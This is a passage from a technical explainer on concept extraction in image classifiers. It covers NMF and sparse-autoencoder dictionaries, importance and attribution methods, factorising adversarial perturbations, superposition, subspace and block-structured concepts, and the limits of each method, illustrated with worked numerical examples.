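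Sobol indices don't always give the best order for removing components. For example, if three components contribute 3, −2 and 1, the score starts at 2. Removing them in the best order (3, 1, −2) gives scores of −1, −2 and 0. Sobol indices depend on the squares of the contributions, so their order is 3, −2, 1, which gives scores of −1, 1 and 0. When no contribution is negative, squaring preserves the order, so Sobol indices are optimal too.

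The same four measures are also optimal on a third test, *μFidelity*. This test removes random fixed-size sets of components and correlates the drop in the score with the total importance of the removed components. With a linear head, the correlation is exactly 1 for all four measures.

These theorems don't show whether the components themselves are right. Gradient × input is optimal for both the pair p₁ and p₂ and the pair q₁ and q₂, although the explanations differ. The theorems also apply only at the penultimate layer. When Fel and colleagues tried eight measures at four depths of a ResNet50, the rankings were generally more faithful at layers closer to the output.

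Kim and colleagues tested importance measures between pairs of layers, where no such theorem applies. Using 100 ImageNet images, they measured how much each component of one ResNet50 layer influenced a component of a later layer. Integrated gradients gave the sharpest fall under deletion and the fastest rise under insertion, so it is probably a better default than the plain gradient for a nonlinear head.

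Importance for single images can also show how a network treats a whole class. Fel and colleagues find the most important component in each image. A component's *prevalence* is how often it comes first, and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images where it comes first. For "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90 per cent of images. A component for piles of round yellow objects had a reliability of only 40 per cent. A low reliability helps to find mistakes, but it doesn't show that the component causes them, since pictures of piles may be harder to classify for other reasons. In one of the mistakes, the network classified an orange as a lemon, apparently because of the peel.

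### Tracing a component to image pixels

Once an analyst knows that a component matters, they can look for what in the image produced it. *CRAFT* does this with the concept attribution maps described earlier, which it computes by differentiating the least-squares solution for the component's weight.

Fel and colleagues use a technique called *implicit differentiation*. For an activation vector a and fixed components M, the non-negative weights w satisfy

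(wM − a)Mᵀ = u, with w ≥ 0, u ≥ 0 and wⱼuⱼ = 0 for every j.

The number uⱼ measures how much the error would rise if the weight wⱼ increased slightly. If wⱼ is positive, uⱼ must be zero, because otherwise a small change in the weight would reduce the error.

These conditions must still hold after a small change in a. If F stands for the equations among them, written so that they equal zero at the solution, the slopes are

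∂(w, u)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(w, u))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a.

The software avoids calculating the inverse matrix by solving the corresponding linear equations.

In the running example, both weights are 1 at the pixel (2, 2, 2), and the slope of the first weight with respect to the three channels is about (0.42, 0.17, −0.08). More activity in the third channel lowers the weight of m₁, even though m₁ isn't active there, because m₂ then accounts for more of the second channel. At the pixel (2, 0, 0), the weights are 0.8 and 0, and u₂ is 0.8. Because u₂ is positive, a tiny change in the activations can't make the second weight positive, so its slope is zero. The slope of the first weight is then (0.4, 0.2, 0).

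The chain rule combines the gradients of the concept weights with respect to the activations and the network's ordinary gradients of the activations with respect to the image pixels. Any gradient-based attribution method can use the result. Methods that don't use gradients are easier to apply, because the analyst can cover parts of the image and solve for the weights each time.

A ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut as a shovel. *CRAFT* ranked "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two components that most influenced this decision, and produced a separate map of the photograph for each. This suggests that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow, and treated the spacesuit as winter clothing.

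However, the components came only from the shovel class. The factorisation had to describe the spacesuit with patterns from that class or leave it in the residual, so "ski pants" may be only the nearest available pattern. In addition, people chose that name by looking at other images. The analyst could test the explanation by setting the two weights to zero and checking whether "shovel" still has the highest score. The residual's contribution would show how much of the score the components can't explain.

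The most active location and the location of the evidence can also differ. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of an image can influence each other from the first layers. The experiment starts with a blank image, inserts patches of the original one by one, and measures how quickly a component's activation recovers. Inserting the patches in the order given by an attribution method restored the activation much faster than starting with the most active patches. Attribution helped a little even for components with localised activity.

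Kim and colleagues describe a component in a similar network that seemed to represent the number three. It was most active in apparently arbitrary places, while the attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, and two dogs and a person in another. Convolutional networks mix information more locally, so the problem should be smaller there, but their deep layers have large receptive fields, and an ordinary weight map can still highlight the wrong place.

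### Factorising a misclassification

So far, the components have come from the activations of ordinary images. Mikriukov and colleagues instead factorised the changes in activations that cause a misclassification. They used *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network mislabel it. In their experiments, each perturbation targeted a particular wrong class, such as changing the label from "pickup" to "banana".

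The researchers tested VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on eight ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. They altered the images using either a gradient-based technique (BIM, PGD or C&W) or a visible patch. For each image, they subtracted the original activations at a deep layer from those of the altered version. They then applied NMF with three components to the differences.

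NMF can't process negative numbers, so they replaced every decrease in activation with zero. The components could therefore describe only what the perturbation added. To test a component m, scaled to length 1, they started from the original activations a and moved to

a + γ(d·m)m,

where d is the full change in activations. They raised γ gradually from 0 and compared the predictions with those for a + γd, which adds the whole change.

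One or two of the three components were often enough to reproduce the misclassification. As γ increased, the network's confidence in the target class rose and its confidence in the original class fell, though more slowly than when the whole change was applied. The remaining component usually strengthened the original class. The published curves show pickups being misclassified as bananas in three networks, and Mikriukov and colleagues report similar behaviour in the others. PCA components had a weaker effect.

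This intervention on the activations shows that moving along these directions can change the prediction. But it would be surprising if none of the components had worked. When the head is linear, the increase in the target's score is the sum of the contributions from the components and from whatever they leave out. If the increase is large, at least one of these contributions must be positive.

The falling confidence in "pickup" is also ambiguous. Confidences are probabilities that add up to 1, so a component can reduce the probability of "pickup" just by raising the score for "banana", without removing any evidence of a pickup.

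### Are a few directions enough?

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the perturbations consist of "few meaningful directions" in the space of activations. They base this on a separate test, in which they counted the PCA components needed to retain a given share of the variance of the changes. For 90 per cent of the variance, they needed between 7.6 and 58.3 per cent of all the components. Converting these percentages into numbers of directions gives:

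| Network | Channels | BIM | C&W | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 272 | 243 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 272 | 276 | 132 |
| MobileNetV3 | 960 | 342 | 254 | 172 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 298 | 270 | 164 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 487 | 248 | 156 |

The shares for PGD were within 0.2 percentage points of those for BIM. Even the smallest number in the table, 100, is hard to call few. The variance is spread unevenly across the components, since only 0.3 to 11.5 per cent of them accounted for half of it. However, activations are usually uneven in this way, so we can't tell whether perturbations are unusual without the same figures for ordinary images.

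The two experiments are compatible because a perturbation can spread over hundreds of directions while only a few of them change the prediction. The evidence supports the claim that a few directions can be enough to change the prediction, but not that the perturbation consists of only a few directions.

Mikriukov and colleagues also compared the directions by cosine similarity. For the same pair of classes, the different techniques produced groups of similar components, and those from the patch stood out most. For perturbations that turned other classes into "taxi" in ResNet50, they found two large groups of about 20 components each, out of what would be 63 in all (seven starting classes, three techniques and three components per case). The groups included components from perturbed vehicles, animals and fruit, so the directions seem to depend more on the target class than on the original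 image.

This pattern is probably real, but the similarity scores may exaggerate it. Vectors without negative entries tend to have fairly high cosine similarity to each other, and BIM and PGD behaved almost identically throughout the study. It is also unclear whether the directions are specific to perturbations. Ordinary photographs of taxis might activate the same directions, and comparing the two sets of components would show whether they do.

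In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues factorised the original and altered images separately. When fire trucks were altered so that a ResNet18 classified them as taxis, a windshield component appeared in both sets, but its map changed and the importance of other components shifted. BIM also produced a component that nobody could interpret. It is hard to tell whether the perturbation or refitting M for each set caused these changes, because NMF can return different components even for similar data. Keeping the original components and solving only for the new weights would separate the two effects.

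### From correlation to intervention

A component that is active in most pictures of wolves correlates with the class "wolf". If removing it from the activations lowers the "wolf" score, the head depends on that component's direction. Even if the component appears to represent snow, neither finding shows that editing the snow out of a photograph would change the label, since the component may not represent snow and the network may use other evidence for a wolf. Several recent studies try to address these gaps, though most use sparse autoencoders rather than NMF.

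Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a prediction, so a drop in the score should be compared with a baseline. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) studies a model that processes both images and text. It subtracts a component in proportion to its activation, then compares the change in the probability of an artistic style with the effect of ten random directions of the same size. An analyst could easily do the same with NMF. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions may have little to do with anything the head uses, so removing an equal amount of another component from the same class would be a harder test.

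The change should also be specific to the component's target. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders on data whose true features are known, and argues that finding the right direction is only correlational evidence. Its test activates one feature at a time, removes the matching component, and divides the drop in that feature's reconstruction by the average change in all the other features. A ratio near 1 means that removing the component affected the other features, on average, as much as its target. For a classifier, an analyst could similarly compare the change in one class score with the changes in the others.

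That study also shows how an intervention can wrongly appear to have no effect. In one check, the component pointed in the opposite direction to the feature it matched, so adding more of it pushed the output below zero. A ReLU then set that output to zero, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a weak effect that is harder to interpret. In a ConvNeXt convolutional network trained to recognise aircraft, removing a component at its most active location had almost no effect on the output, and removing it everywhere changed the scores only modestly. Covering the corresponding region of the image had a larger effect, and expanding the covered region increased it.

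One explanation is that the evidence is spread over several components, as in the wheel and headlight example, so that removing only one leaves the prediction intact. Another is that the covered region contained evidence unrelated to the component. Covering part of a photograph also creates an unusual image, which may lower the score by itself. The researchers tested only eight hand-picked components, removing them one at a time. Removing groups of components would help distinguish the first explanation from the others.

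*OCCAM* (2026) changes only the image. It identifies concepts in a photograph, removes them one at a time and records how the classifier's scores change, then combines the results over many images. This tests what people usually want to know, such as whether snow in a photograph affects the label, and it doesn't require access to the network's activations. But it can't show which components of the network are responsible, and the result may depend on what replaces the removed object.

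With a linear head, an analyst can combine both kinds of intervention. Suppose that editing a wheel out of a photograph lowers the average weight of the "wheel" component from 1 to 0.2, and that m·f is 2. The component then accounts for a drop of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the class score. If the score actually falls by 4, 40 per cent of the wheel's effect passes through the "wheel" component, and the rest passes through other components or the residual.

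## What if concepts outnumber the components or are not single directions?

Part of a wheel's effect may bypass the "wheel" component because the concept doesn't have the form needed for the factorisation to capture it. An analyst who writes A as WM with a small k assumes that the probing set contains only a few concepts and that each lies along a single direction in channel space. But a layer could represent more concepts than it has channels, and a single concept could span a plane or follow a curve. The analyst may also lose information before factorising, by replacing negative activations with zeros and stacking the activation pixels without regard to their positions.

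### More concepts than channels

Suppose a layer has two channels and represents "wheel" as (1, 0), "grass" as (0, 1) and "fence" as (1, 1). The activation pixel (1, 1) could then be a fence or a wheel on grass. Infinitely many mixtures of the two also fit, because the weights (1 − t, 1 − t, t) on wheel, grass and fence reproduce the pixel exactly for every t from 0 to 1.

All of these readings have zero squared error, so the analyst needs another criterion to choose between them, usually a preference for as few active components as possible. This selects the fence reading, which needs one active component instead of two or three.

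The preference relies on concepts rarely occurring together. If wheels and grass each appear in 2 per cent of patches, independently of each other, both appear in 0.04 per cent. If fences appear in 1 per cent of patches, "fence" is the right reading of about 96 per cent of the (1, 1) pixels. If wheels and grass each appear in 20 per cent of patches instead, both appear in 4 per cent, and with fences still at 1 per cent, the "fence" reading is wrong about four times out of five.

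Researchers call this sharing of channels *superposition*. It becomes more useful as the number of channels grows, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other than exactly at right angles. If few concepts are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*, as three conditions in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*: there are many more components than channels, any two components are nearly at right angles, and each activation uses only a few components.

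The usual evidence for superposition is that single channels often respond to several unrelated things. This is only weak evidence that concepts outnumber channels, because it would also happen if a layer had no more concepts than channels but the concepts' directions did not line up with the channel axes.

In this example, NMF with two components would return "wheel" and "grass" and represent every fence as a mix of the two. The residual would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake to the analyst. Adding a third component wouldn't help, because it couldn't reduce the residual further and could point anywhere between the other two.

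Factorising one class at a time reduces the problem, since pictures of one class probably contain fewer concepts than pictures of all classes. Extracting 25 components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give 25,000 components for the 2,048 channels of ResNet50's last block, although many would be near-copies of each other. In their 2023 comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues noted that combining the components from every class usually gives more components than channels. They also saw it as an advantage of NMF that its components don't have to be at right angles, because this lets concepts that share channels overlap.

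### Sparse autoencoders as a larger dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to find all the concepts at once. It approximates A by WM, as NMF does, but k is usually several times the number of channels and a small network computes the weights. For an activation pixel a, the calculation is

w = σ((a − b)E) and a ≈ wM + b,

where E is a matrix with c rows and k columns, b is a vector of c numbers, and σ sets most of the weights to zero. In the TopK version, σ keeps a fixed number of the largest weights. Other versions use a penalty on the total weight or learn a threshold for each component. Training adjusts E, M and b by gradient descent to reduce the squared error.

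In the two-channel example, suppose each component has length 1, so "fence" becomes (0.71, 0.71), and E is the transpose of M. The products of the pixel (1, 1) with the three components are then 1, 1 and 1.41. If σ keeps only the largest, the autoencoder represents the pixel as "fence" with a weight of 1.41, which reproduces the pixel exactly.

The pixel (2, 1), a fence with a wheel in front of it, is harder. The products are 2 for "wheel", 1 for "grass" and 2.12 for "fence". Keeping the two largest selects the right components, but their weights should be 1 and 1.41, so the reconstruction is (3.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1). Training improves E, but one multiplication and a cutoff can't always find the weights that a full optimisation would. Researchers call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*.

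In return, the autoencoder is fast. It can be trained on millions of activations in small batches, and scoring a new image takes one multiplication by E instead of a separate least-squares problem for every pixel. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) attribute the autoencoder's popularity to these advantages.

The reconstruction still loses some information. When Qin and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with a published autoencoder's reconstructions, average accuracy fell from 57.5 to 56.6 per cent on six general image-classification benchmarks and from 71.1 to 69.5 per cent on six more specialised ones. This version of CLIP is a vision transformer, so the loss in a convolutional network may differ.

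In this result, "few active components" meant an average of 916 per ImageNet picture, which is under 3 per cent of the dictionary but far more than a person could look through for one image.

### Unstable components and a way to constrain them

When a dictionary is large, training can arrive at many different sets of components. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares five dictionary-learning methods on four models, each at five levels of sparsity. Small changes to the dataset could considerably change the components an autoencoder learned. The older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

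The paper's remedy is to require every component to be a weighted average of real activations. This means M = BA, where B has non-negative entries and each row sums to 1. The components then lie in the *convex hull* of the activations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Analysts can add this condition to an existing autoencoder without changing how the encoder selects the active components.

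If the activation pixels are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their hull is the triangle with those corners. It contains (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1), so requiring components to lie in the hull rules out those unlike anything the layer produces. But the triangle contains a point in every non-negative direction, so infinitely many sets of components remain possible. As with k-means centroids, the condition also excludes some concepts that never occur alone.

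This limited effect fits the doubts that *Ablating Archetypes* raises about the method's stability. The hull still helps guard against strange components, but an analyst has to repeat the training to find out which components are stable.

### Why one region can break into several components

Even a stable autoencoder can divide a visible region in an odd way. Suppose four neighbouring locations show a lawn, and two nearly identical components fit grass. If the second component fits two of the locations slightly better, the objective favours using it there, and each component's weight map has holes where the other is used.

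Mencattini and colleagues trace this partly to an implicit assumption in the objective. The objective computes the error and the sparsity penalty separately at each location and adds them up, which amounts to treating the concepts at neighbouring locations as independent. Rearranging the locations therefore leaves the total unchanged, as it does in NMF.

The activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer, clearly violate this assumption. A location's true neighbours explained more of its activation than an equally large set of random locations from the same image did. Mencattini and colleagues therefore divided the weights into a smooth part S and a local part R, so that

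A ≈ (S + R)M.

The objective penalises differences between the smooth weights of neighbouring locations. For the local weights, the penalty favours contrast between neighbours, so these weights can represent edges and small objects. The encoder first estimates S at a location from the neighbouring locations alone, then estimates R from what S does not reproduce.

They first tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four ways of selecting the active components. With TopK and BatchTopK, the spatial version recovered the concepts better but reconstructed the activations less well in every setting. Simple ReLU autoencoders showed a similar trade-off, with better recovery in about 85 per cent of settings. With a learned threshold for each component, the spatial version nearly always did better at both recovery and reconstruction.

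For the test on DINOv2, they used ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have labelled every region. They found the best component for each labelled class and divided its detection score by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. This ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent for TopK autoencoders. A measure of whether locations in the same region had similar weights rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Blind ratings of the maps by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also improved.

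The region measure is weak evidence because the training rewards neighbours for having similar weights. The comparison with labels is stronger evidence, though ADE20K's labels cover continuous regions and so also favour smooth maps. The new encoder also receives information from several locations, while the ordinary one receives a single activation. Mencattini and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from that of the spatial penalty by switching off the penalty in an otherwise identical model on the artificial data. The penalty still improved detection by up to 6.9 percentage points.

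The spatial autoencoder explained less of the variation than the ordinary one did, especially in fine detail. The gap was 0.11 for broad patterns and 0.37 for the finest ones, on a scale where 1 is all of the variation. An analyst who suspects that a network relies on small cues should therefore be wary of the spatial version.

These results may not carry over to a convolutional layer with a 7 by 7 grid. Neighbouring activation pixels have heavily overlapping receptive fields, so they should also resemble each other, but a wheel may cover only one grid location. Making neighbours more similar could then blur the concept instead of repairing it.

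### Testing large dictionaries against labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more components bring the dictionary closer to concepts that people would recognise. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 components on bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. The activations came from two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Each image was represented by a single vector, so the test can't show whether the components locate concepts within an image.

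The researchers counted a component as present in an image if its weight was above zero, then looked for components that were present in the same images as an attribute. One component may be present in only some of the images that have the attribute. If four images show a striped belly and a component is present in two of them and no others, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.67. Adding a second component that is present in only the other two images raises the pair's F1 score to 1.

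Their method chose up to three such complementary components for each attribute. This consistently did better than using the best single component, which suggests that the autoencoders often split a labelled concept across several components. Because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

A component could still match a concept because it responds to things that tend to occur with that concept. One component that matched "sports ball" was active in tennis pictures in general, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one way. After checking these, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed.

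Their perturbation score measures whether the matched components switch on or off as they should. Suppose that in 100 bird pairs, the components for the new attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of 0.35, while those for the old attribute switch off 30 times and on 5 times, an average change of −0.25. The score is the difference, 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60.

With CLIP and the bird photographs, TopK autoencoders matched the labels best with 2,048 components, but their perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the perturbation scores of most types declined beyond about 512 to 1,024 components, although the match with the labels kept improving or levelled off. The components of larger dictionaries therefore correlated better with the labels but responded less reliably when the labelled thing changed.

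Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size varied. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and one type of autoencoder kept improving on the bird images up to the largest sizes. Too little data may also explain some of the decline on the bird images, since reconstruction error on test images rose with dictionary size for two types of autoencoder. It can't explain the decline on the everyday scenes, where larger dictionaries reconstructed the test images better.

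The vectors from this version of CLIP have 768 or 1,024 entries, depending on where the analyst reads them, so the autoencoders that did well with 256 or 512 components had fewer components than dimensions. This doesn't refute superposition, because the labels cover only some of the concepts in the network. But it gives an analyst little reason to assume that a larger dictionary will be easier to understand.

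The test itself is somewhat noisy. When people checked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11 per cent. Components matched to attributes that should not have changed also switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but for birds it is large enough to matter when interpreting an individual component.

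### Concepts as planes and larger subspaces

A larger dictionary still assigns each concept to one direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) argue in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* that one direction is too narrow for concepts that vary in appearance, such as the shirts of basketball players. They define a concept as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space.

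Suppose a red shirt gives the activation pixel (1, 0, 0), a blue shirt (0, 1, 0) and a purple shirt (1, 1, 0), while a ball gives (0, 0, 1) or, when it is more prominent, (0, 0, 2). The purple pixel is the sum of the red and blue ones, and the red pixel is the purple one minus the blue. The two ball pixels are multiples of each other. Each pixel can therefore be rebuilt using only others in its own group.

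*Sparse subspace clustering* uses this property to find the groups:

1. The algorithm writes each activation pixel as a combination of as few other pixels as practical.
2. It links pixels that appear in each other's combinations and divides the resulting network of links into clusters.
3. It runs PCA within each cluster and keeps as many directions as the cluster seems to need.

In this example, the shirt concept would be the plane of the first two channels, and the ball concept would be the line of the third. To map a concept, Vielhaben and colleagues measure the angle between each activation pixel and the concept's subspace. The pixel (1, 1, 1), for example, is about 35 degrees from the shirt plane. The angle does not depend on the activation's strength, so a very faint pixel such as (0.01, 0, 0) would count as a perfect match for the shirt concept.

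The method was tested on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. For basketball pictures in VGG16, it found shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls. PCA had no component for the ball and split the varied shirts and backgrounds among several directions. PCA did better on pictures of golden retrievers, which look more alike, but still produced two directions for the nose.

In another test on ResNet50, they covered the regions of the most important concepts first and filled the gaps with plausible image content. Accuracy fell faster for their concepts than for those from ACE or PCA. They point out that this test depends on both the quality of the concepts and how well they are ranked, and ACE's ranking came from a different measure. More seriously, they left out NMF, whose concepts users in earlier tests had found much easier to recognise than PCA's.

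In the shirt example, NMF with three components would return the red shirt, the blue shirt and the ball. It would reproduce all five pixels exactly, but the analyst would have to notice that the two shirt components belong together. Subspace clustering finds this connection automatically. But larger subspaces fit more pixels, so the choice of dimension can determine how much counts as one concept.

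*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) also groups activation pixels and describes each group by its main principal directions. It adds importance scores that together account for the whole prediction. In the comparison by Pham and colleagues, MCD's maps spread over more parts than CRAFT's, which may be because its subspaces are too large.

### Curved families of features

Some concepts vary continuously. The direction a curve faces can turn through a full circle, and a layer could represent it as the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle. No single direction covers the circle, but two directions do if the analyst treats them as one unit, called a *block*:

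| Orientation | Weights in the block | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 and 0 | 1 |

The length shows that a curve is present, and the two weights show which way it faces. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders on this principle. Their *block-sparse featurizers* reconstruct an activation from a few active blocks, selected by the length of each block's weights. Within an active block, the weights can take any value, including negative ones.

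A layer with ReLUs can't output −1, but it could represent the same circle with four channels that respond to curves facing right, up, left and down. Each channel would be the only active one at some orientation, so NMF with four components would return the four channels. Every weight map would be correct, but the analyst might report four concepts and miss that they form one continuous family.

InceptionV1, a convolutional network, shows evidence of such a family. Earlier research had found neurons that each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder had filled the gaps between them with additional narrow components. Fel and colleagues found one block that stayed active at every orientation. They allowed it 16 dimensions and measured how its output changed as they rotated artificial curves.

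Three repeating patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The first repeated once in a full turn (59 per cent), the second repeated twice (18 per cent), and the third repeated three times (12 per cent). The second pattern is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which may explain why some of the known neurons respond to both.

The block describes the activations more simply than a row of separate detectors. But a few such patterns are often enough to describe smooth changes around a circle, and the measurement can't show that later layers use the block as a unit. One could test this by changing the position within the block while keeping its length fixed, and measuring the next layer's response.

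In a test on artificial data built from known lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes, the blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. The comparison with the autoencoder is less informative, because the scoring paired each shape with a single unit. In the autoencoder, a unit is one direction, which can't reproduce a circle.

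The evidence about how common these families are comes from DINOv3, a vision transformer. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe its activations, including the list of active components, their weights and the remaining error. Using blocks shortens the list: choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate components out of 3,000 takes about 239. The shortest descriptions used blocks with two to four dimensions, and even blocks with 16 available dimensions used only about three on average. These figures may not hold for convolutional networks, whose layers may organise concepts differently.

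### What clipping negative values removes

NMF requires non-negative activations. A ReLU guarantees this, but many newer networks use smoother functions such as SiLU, whose output can fall to about −0.28, or GELU, whose output can fall to about −0.17. EfficientNetV2, one of the networks in the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, normally uses SiLU. Transformer layers can produce much more negative values because their outputs often don't pass through an activation function.

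The simplest solution is to clip every negative activation to zero, but this can make different activations identical. For example, (2, −0.2) and (2, 0) both become (2, 0). If the head weights the two channels by 1 and 5, the scores are 1 and 2 before clipping but both are 2 afterwards, and using more components cannot restore the difference.

Many small losses from clipping can also add up. Suppose 50 channels have the value 2 and 1,000 have the value −0.1. Clipping the negative values to zero removes less than 5 per cent of the squared size of the activations, but it raises the score by 2 if the head gives each negative channel a weight of 0.02. If those weights had mixed signs, most of the changes would cancel. An analyst can separate the loss due to clipping from the loss due to factorisation by running the head on the clipped activations before factorising them.

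One way to keep the negative values is to give each channel two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. The pixel (2, −0.2) then becomes (2, 0, 0, 0.2), which NMF accepts. But a reconstruction may contain both a positive and a negative part for the same channel, which no real activation does. Another option is semi-NMF, but its components can cancel each other out, so the argument that NMF tends to find separate parts no longer applies.

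Qin and colleagues avoid clipping by changing the network. They added a ReLU to CLIP's final layer and trained the model from scratch with 72 times as many output dimensions. Its average accuracy on the six general benchmarks was 75.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 for an ordinary version, but it was worse at finding the right picture for a caption, with 43.7 per cent correct against 45.5. In smaller experiments, the ReLU reduced performance unless they also increased the number of dimensions, which fits the idea that non-negative concepts need more of them. Because the method requires training a new network, it doesn't help an analyst explain an existing one.

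### When the arrangement matters

The order of the rows doesn't affect the factorisation, so it can find a face as a concept only if the network has already combined the eyes and mouth within single activation pixels.

How much this matters depends on the layers that follow. If the last convolutional layer is followed only by global average pooling and a linear layer, rearranging its locations can't change the score, because pooling also ignores position. Factorising that layer therefore loses nothing about the arrangement that the network could use. Earlier layers are followed by filters that do respond to particular arrangements, so two images with the same rows in a different order can lead to different predictions.

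### The case for a small factorisation

A small factorisation can work with much less data. A sparse autoencoder with eight components per channel on a layer of 2,048 channels has about 67 million numbers in E and M. The 5 million activation values from fifty photographs are far too few to determine them. With ten components, NMF has only about 20,000 numbers in M, and five images were enough for Collins and colleagues.

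A small k also makes the weights for a new image unique. With M fixed, finding the weights is a convex problem, and it has a single best answer if the components are linearly independent, which requires a small k. In the two-channel example with three components, the problem is still convex, but every t from 0 to 1 gives an equally good answer. Choosing the best few active components from a large dictionary is NP-hard, so an autoencoder relies on a learned approximation. Unique weights remove one source of disagreement, though they don't make M itself unique.

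With only 10 or 25 components, an analyst can check them all, looking at weak examples as well as strong ones and removing each component or pair of components to see how the prediction changes. If two components appear on the same kind of object, plotting their weights against each other may reveal a plane or a curve.

These advantages apply to narrow questions, such as what a network uses to recognise rabbits. An analyst who wants a catalogue for all 1,000 classes would have to merge thousands of separate components, including hundreds of versions of grass. A single large dictionary suits that task better, if the analyst has enough images to train it several times and keeps only the components that recur.
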